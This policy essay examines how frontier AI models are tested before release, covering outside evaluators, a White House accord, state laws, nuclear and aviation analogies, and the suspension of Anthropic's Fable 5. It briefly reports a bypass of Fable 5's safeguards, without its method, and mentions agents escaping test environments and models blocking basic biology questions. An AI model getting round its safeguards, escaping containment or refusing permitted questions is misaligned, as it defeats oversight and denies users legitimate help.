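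METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected it to use its own funds for the embedded work. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It also acknowledged that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and let it use AI products without paying for all the computing power.

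METR replies that it controls its own research methods, and it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills an evaluation needs against possible bias. It also keeps the embedded team separate from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A more general defence is that experts are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, says there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

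That is a good reason to allow evaluators who have personal ties to the industry. It is a weaker reason to allow commercial ties, which a different source of funding could remove. A pooled fund could pay evaluators without letting developers choose who assesses them. Evaluators would still depend on the company's goodwill for access, so they would also need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

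### A standards body for the industry

Even an independent evaluator has to decide what counts as passing. If evaluators use different tests, an operator cannot compare their conclusions, and a developer can look for a lenient one. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a common body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". According to Rubio-Licht, who cites CNN, the essay prompted talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release.

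FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, so it can hire staff without Congress voting on its budget, and it can draw on people who understand the business. Federal law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

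An AI standards body formed by agreement could quickly publish common tests, which would help buyers, but it could not stop a developer that disliked its results from leaving and continuing to sell its models. Cooperation among competitors can also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination useful for slowing development are legally difficult and would need government support.

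Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading companies could write standards that suit their own models and burden smaller rivals. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but also cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight.

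Elon Musk suggested that rival developers, including several Chinese companies, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and each developer would have to show its unreleased product to competitors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

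- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure someone fixes what they find.

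Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. However, Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and as of early October his new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had no assigned role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The task force's head, former SEC chairman Jay Clayton, has pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry.

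The deadlines came later, at a meeting of officials and company representatives on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce by then how they will put the internal controls in place, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board review is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review compliance.

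On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings. The commitments are still better than no outside check, particularly at companies that have done less than Anthropic. But the four layers test only whether a developer's controls work as the developer intended. Like OpenAI's framework, they leave out common-cause failure.

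### What state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer could comply by reporting that none were. A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

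*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. The team considers the law a first step and urges California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Verification is the less developed half of the scheme, because a state office needs its own skilled staff to tell whether a company's report is right.

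The study also illustrates how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a trade group whose members would gain work from stronger verification. These ties don't show that the study's advice is wrong, and it discloses the new jobs and Stosz's post at the research nonprofit Transluce.

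Two other California bills deal with the assessors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That would have rewarded developers for accepting outside review, but private certifiers might have been lenient to win clients. AB 1405, introduced the same year by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

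New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows SB 53, but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires audits from 2028. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluation, which was a fair description of the duties already in force, since the Illinois requirement starts only in 2028. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

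Congress could override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei opposed broad federal pre-emption and presented his five principles as a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Nuclear inspectors and Boeing's certifiers

Other industries have tried both inspection by peers and assessment from inside the company. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other utilities, to inspect each nuclear plant. David Victor of the University of California San Diego says in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the utilities had an interest in policing each other because the public's trust in the whole industry depended on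 its worst performer.

INPO inspects a plant roughly every two years and gives it a grade. It keeps the grade from the public but announces it to the assembled chief executives of the other utilities. A poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers and can raise the plant's insurance premium. The secrecy encourages plant staff to be candid, but it also prevents local residents from learning how the plant was graded.

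Peer pressure was not always enough. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the company's board, and the top executives left. Victor similarly says that, historically, successful self-regulation has almost always had a government behind it that was ready to step in. He thinks the threat of government intervention is weak in Washington and sees this as a big risk for AI.

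Inspectors also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid, although both INPO and the federal regulator had inspected the plant for years.

AI developers share some of the utilities' motive, since a disaster caused by one company's agents could turn the public against all of them. But most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so they had little to lose by lending each other inspectors and sharing lessons. AI developers compete directly and guard their designs, as Anthropic's limits on METR show. Victor adds that nuclear inspectors dealt mainly with how an existing technology was operated, while some of AI's danger comes from inventing new systems. Peer inspection therefore seems better suited to checking how companies secure, monitor and update their models than to predicting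 what a new model will do.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when the assessors work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but has long delegated much of the technical work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees acted on the FAA's behalf while reporting to Boeing managers. They had expert knowledge and full access to the aircraft.

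The Boeing 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether it would be dangerous if that sensor failed, but Boeing kept the design, and the FAA officials responsible for certification did not fully understand the changes. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

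A House committee investigating the crashes found that the delegated employees had sometimes failed to pass important information to the FAA. It also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over who could do this work and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with it.

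METR's embedded evaluators are better placed than Boeing's certifiers in two ways, because they don't work for the company they assess and can publish without its approval. Accenture's staff don't work for Anthropic either, but Anthropic pays Accenture. Boeing's certifiers, however, acted for an agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft. If METR's team found a dangerous flaw in a model a week before its release, it could warn Anthropic and then the public, but no federal agency would have a duty to respond.

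## Government agencies test it by agreement with the company

In the United States and Britain, government agencies test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. An agency that finds a danger can warn infrastructure operators and the officials who defend federal networks. Formally, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

### The case for testing by agreement

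Intelligence agencies may know which software flaws a hostile state is already exploiting, which networks contain those flaws and what the attackers still cannot do. A tester with that knowledge can check whether a new model would supply the capabilities the attackers lack. The agencies could not share this knowledge with most private evaluators without endangering their sources.

CAISI reports that developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, which they withhold from the public. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

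A government also has duties to patients, passengers and account holders who did not choose the model. It is better placed than any company to ask all the large operators which model they rely on, which helps it notice the risk of a common-cause failure.

Supporters of voluntary testing add that it can begin quickly. A licensing system would need a statute, detailed rules and trained staff, which could take years, while developers now release frontier models every few months. An agency and a company can sign an agreement much faster and revise it when the technology changes. Companies may also be more candid with testers who cannot punish them, as nuclear plant staff seem to be with INPO's inspectors.

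A developer can decline testing, which is the obvious weakness of this approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers do not take part, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government that collects sensitive details about many models creates a target for attackers.

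### The American testing centre

The Commerce Department's centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute, and reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, but it kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

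The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and it renegotiated its two older ones. Meta is not among these five companies, although Tom's Hardware counts them as every major American frontier developer. The centre has no permanent basis in law, so a future Commerce secretary could reorganise or close it.

The centre, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under the mandate on NIST's page of the same name, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks". Staff must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks could conflict, because a published finding that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign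 government justify regulating it.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

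In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety findings. It still publishes some work. NIST lists a 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and guidance, issued under the centre's new name, on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The missing findings seem to be mainly about American models, which American hospitals and utilities are most likely to buy.

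In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed this from a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press for the ABC News article.

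The change could give the centre's findings more influence, because its testers would work closer to the decision-makers. In June, the findings seem to have had little effect on the decision to block Fable 5. But Cairncross also took part in the talks over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the testers would report to someone who helps negotiate releases. If he favoured a release, they would have reason to soften a finding that counted against it, and few people would find out unless the results were published.

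### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of its second section concerns the defence of government and infrastructure networks. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a procedure with the help of other officials. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The procedure has five steps:

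1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
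3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

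The order ties the 30-day period to the date when the trusted partners get the model, and the Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. Some news reports have instead described it as a period before public release. For example, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that companies could give the government early access for up to 30 days "before broader release".

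Suppose a developer plans to give a model to chosen banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government's 30 days would end on 1 March. The order doesn't set how long the partners must have the model before the public gets it, or require another government test if the developer changes the model in between. If a developer gave its partners and the public access on the same day, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government's period would end on the day of general release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

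The last part of section 3 prevents agencies from citing the section as authority for a mandatory system of "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but it does not stop them from requiring a licence under another law. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have by statute. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department apparently used one of those powers against Anthropic.

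The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already work on AI and cybersecurity for defence agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the assessors could check the test while keeping it secret. Publishing it could help developers train models to pass.

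The Federation also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. Without them, a rural water utility that wants early access to find flaws in its own software cannot tell how to qualify, and a chosen company's competitor does not know why it was excluded. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that gave dangerous help with biology would not become a covered frontier model for that reason, though CAISSI might still test it for biological risks under its own agreements. Section 3 also does not direct anyone to find out how many essential services would fail together if a model failed.

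The administration finished its framework in time for the August deadline, a White House official said in Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The framework provides for voluntary tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Talks on the next steps had begun by 4 August. The government's two largest interventions of the year came before then, so neither shows how the finished framework works.

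### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an order that barred even the company's own foreign employees from using them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials gave a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as the reason. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass.

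Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked. It replied that the bypass unlocked the model's hacking abilities in one specific case and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. It claimed that other public models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to every company, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

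The government has not published its side, so the case for the order has to be drawn from what officials told Anthropic and what others have argued. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so a related model was suitable for the public two months later mainly because of its safeguards. An official who heard that someone had bypassed those safeguards could reasonably decide to stop access before assessing the damage. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said Anthropic had invited such treatment by promoting its product as if it were a weapon.

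Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is the most important part of the dispute, and the government could have tested it in a few days. If the comparison is right, the order did little to protect the country, because an attacker could have switched to a competitor's model. If it is wrong, Anthropic was selling a more dangerous tool than it realised.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the act, the department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many of these letters to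 American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Just Security says such letters have been used before but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Earlier letters typically concerned particular buyers, whereas this one covered every foreigner and a product that had been under no export controls. The reported danger was hacking, which does not obviously fit a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department had a good answer to this objection, because it never released the letter.

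The order also did not match the danger very well. Export law deals with foreign access, but an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign criminal. The order protected the public from American misuse only because Anthropic shut everyone out when it could not check nationality. A company with reliable identity checks could have complied and kept selling the model to Americans.

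Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration and now a critic of it, said he could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security. Nothing published since has settled the question. Just Security points out that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do about it.

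The two sides negotiated for about two weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could give Mythos 5 to selected organisations again. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added its new classifier. When Fable 5 returned the next day, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions.

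Anthropic also concluded from the dispute that the industry has no shared way to judge how serious a bypass is, so the company and the government could reach opposite conclusions about the same one. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic is working on a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Agreement on severity would make a future order easier to predict, though the companies drafting the framework all sell AI models or access to them.

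### The GPT-5.6 preview

On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, and began the limited preview the government had requested. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Quartz reports that the preview had roughly 20 partners.

OpenAI's own rules did not require this limit. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the Critical level for cybersecurity. The limit also applied to Terra and Luna, which are cheaper and less capable.

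OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that, in the selection process, it shared names and the government gave feedback. The company expected to add more customers a week later. It used the preview for further testing, in which human experts spent two more weeks trying to break the safeguards. It objected to the arrangement as a long-term model, saying that the arrangement kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend networks.

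CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios's *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected that account, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the June order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

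Sam Altman described the process in a different tone, telling CNBC that Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from its releases and from any restriction on its rivals, which would make it a less credible tester of both OpenAI's systems and its rivals' systems.

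### Whether the companies had a choice

The Fable 5 suspension was compulsory. Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test its models, but that agreement did not protect the company from the order or give it a hearing beforehand.

The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify. No known law or order required OpenAI to hold the models back, so the White House official may be right that nobody granted legal permission. But OpenAI probably had much less choice in practice than in law. When it received the request, the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's product off the market with a private letter, and the controls on that product were still in force. OpenAI said it accepted the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it thought refusing might have delayed the release further.

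"Voluntary" is therefore accurate for CAISI's testing agreements and the procedure in section 3. It is wrong for Fable 5, and for GPT-5.6 it leaves out the pressure on the company. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime" that uses existing legal powers in a new way. Ball describes an informal licensing system without consistent rules.

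Supporters of the informal approach can point out that all the affected models were back or on general sale within three weeks, except Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public. A formal licence could easily have taken longer. The government also got Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and OpenAI to do more testing without waiting for Congress.

This arrangement leaves nobody clearly responsible. A licensing authority normally has to state its reasons, and a company can challenge them in court. If officials influence a release and then deny having approved it, the company has no decision to appeal. If GPT-5.6 had caused a serious failure in July, the White House could have told the public that the decision was OpenAI's. An operator planning to build on a new model would also have had no published test to help it predict whether the government would interrupt access. In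 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Some proposals in Congress would at least make testing before release mandatory.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the companies signed the White House accord. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. The announcement gave no timetable, but the group has 120 days to report, according to Reuters, cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Counting from the announcement, the group's report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

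Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the group's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The group will look at dangers to energy, transport, finance, emergency services and the water supply. Under its reported charter, it would also examine whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. This requirement would fill part of the gap in voluntary testing, because even a developer that had declined testing would have to tell officials about failures after release.

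At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted its charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), in the conservative outlet RedState, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton told CNBC that the group had also set out a path to ensure that companies carry out the accord. This is a larger role than the announcement gave the group, although he did not describe any penalties.

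The group's membership may cause difficulties. One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and David Sacks is an outside participant. Both men have publicly attacked Anthropic, one of the companies whose treatment the group will discuss. Clayton's appointment also strengthens the intelligence agencies, which had already sought a larger role in evaluating models. Giving them that role makes sense if the main danger is a cyberattack, but an intelligence agency is less likely than a standards institute to publish its findings.

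Democrats in Congress have criticised the plan on other grounds. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would lead to concrete protections. The group can only recommend, so any new legal duty to report incidents would probably need legislation.

### First access for Washington or London

UK AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, also tests models only with the developers' consent. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's account of that report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official justified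 it by saying that the developers were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The effect on the institute was smaller than some headlines suggested. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said this was because Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. That limit would have excluded the institute whether or not the White House had singled it out.

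The American argument for going first is that a model able to find unknown flaws should be used to repair American systems before anyone abroad can use it. Every additional organisation with access also makes a leak more likely. But two teams will probably find more faults than one, and the British team is better funded. British hospitals and banks may come to depend on the same models, so their government would want to know about any dangers before release. If American testing took all the time before release, Britain could test the model only after it was in use.

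Governments can also test models together instead of in sequence. The American and British institutes have jointly tested models before release, and NIST lists another joint exercise since the American institute became CAISI. Joint testing would give neither government a head start, which may be why the White House did not propose it.

The dispute eased within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome is (The Indian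 Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain has no major developer, so it can lose early access if either the American developers or the US government decides to end it.

### New York's public testing centre

On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the first testing centre run by an American state. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is based at the public Binghamton University and draws on more than 80 researchers from around the state. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a research consortium with about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private money, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are the centre's interim directors.

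The centre's researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they compromise privacy. Morrisett told CBS News, in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, that the researchers could also work on preventing agents from escaping the closed environments where developers test them. Hochul said the state needed to create the centre because the federal government had not acted. As a state project, the centre does not report to the White House, and its findings are meant to inform public officials.

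The centre's main limitation is that it can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot test unreleased models, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out. New York's RAISE Act will not change that, because it does not require developers to hand over a model before release. The researchers will presumably have to test most commercial models in the version that any customer can use, with its safeguards in place. They could examine open-weight models more thoroughly, because anyone can download the parameters and remove the safeguards.

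The centre could still help operators. A hospital in Buffalo considering a model already on the market could use an independent test of it, especially while CAISI publishes so little about American models. Researchers could also repeat their tests after each update and report whether the model had changed. But they could not prevent a dangerous release, and if they found a serious fault in a widely used model, the developer would have to fix it while customers were relying on it.

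## A public authority must approve it or can block it

Neither New York's testing centre nor CAISSI can take a dangerous model off the market. Some legislators and scientists want a public authority that can. Their main argument is that an authority created by statute could decide on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk, such as hospital patients and the owners of computers that someone else's AI agent breaks into. Voters could then hold the legislators who created it to account.

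The argument usually includes two conditions. The authority should publish its rules, so that developers know beforehand what evidence they need, and developers should have a right of appeal. The June order against Fable 5 shows why developers might want both, since it came in a private letter and without a hearing.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, acknowledged that responsible companies had worked with the government after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do, but said "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". Ten House members from both parties took a similar view in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, they warned against relying on risky testing and "self-selected public reporting" of incidents.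 A day before the letter, President Trump argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could help China. The June dispute partly supports him, since officials were able to stop Fable 5, though apparently only by using an export law.

### Prior approval and blocking power

Prior approval means a developer may not release a system until the authority agrees, while a blocking power lets the developer release it unless the authority steps in. Either power can stop a system that everyone knows to be dangerous, but when the evidence is incomplete and the authority has not decided, only prior approval prevents the release.

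If testers cannot tell after ten days of testing whether a new model could disable a power grid's control systems, a prior approval rule keeps it off the market, because the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. If the authority only has the power to block, the model can be released, because the authority has to show that it is dangerous. A shortage of staff delays safe models under prior approval and lets dangerous ones through under a blocking power.

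The two powers also give officials different incentives. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will get the blame, while few people will notice the benefits lost to a delay, so officials who must give approval have a reason to ask for one more test. Officials who can only block a model have a reason to wait, because blocking it means confronting the company and, once the model is on sale, its customers. The longer they wait, the more hospitals and banks a suspension will disrupt.

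Legislators can combine the two designs. They can require prior approval but let the developer release the model if the authority misses a deadline, which makes approval work more like a blocking power. They can also give the authority a blocking power and require the developer to notify it several weeks before release. This is closer to prior approval because officials can act before anyone depends on the model.

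### American bills

Three American proposals, the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI fall at different points between the two designs. The table lists the strictest first.

| Law or proposal | Before release | If the authority does nothing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | The provider completes a security assessment and files with the regulator | The service stays closed to the public | In force since August 2023 |
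| American AI Security Act | The NSA reviews the model and recommends changes | The developer may release the model after the deadline | In committee in the House |
| EU AI Act | The developer assesses and reduces the risks | The model goes on sale | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer publishes a report on the model | The model goes on sale | In committee in the House |
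| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer tests the model and discloses its findings | The model goes on sale | A draft shown to lawmakers |

Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The developer would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the review would last 30 days, with one 30-day extension.

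The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from an agency that is slow or stalls on purpose. It could also tempt an unsure agency to issue demanding recommendations on the last day, since missing the deadline would allow the release. Much would depend on the Commerce Department's rules about which changes need a new review. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale 19 days after switching it off. If the new classifier had counted as a substantial modification, a full 30-day review would have kept the repaired model off the market longer.

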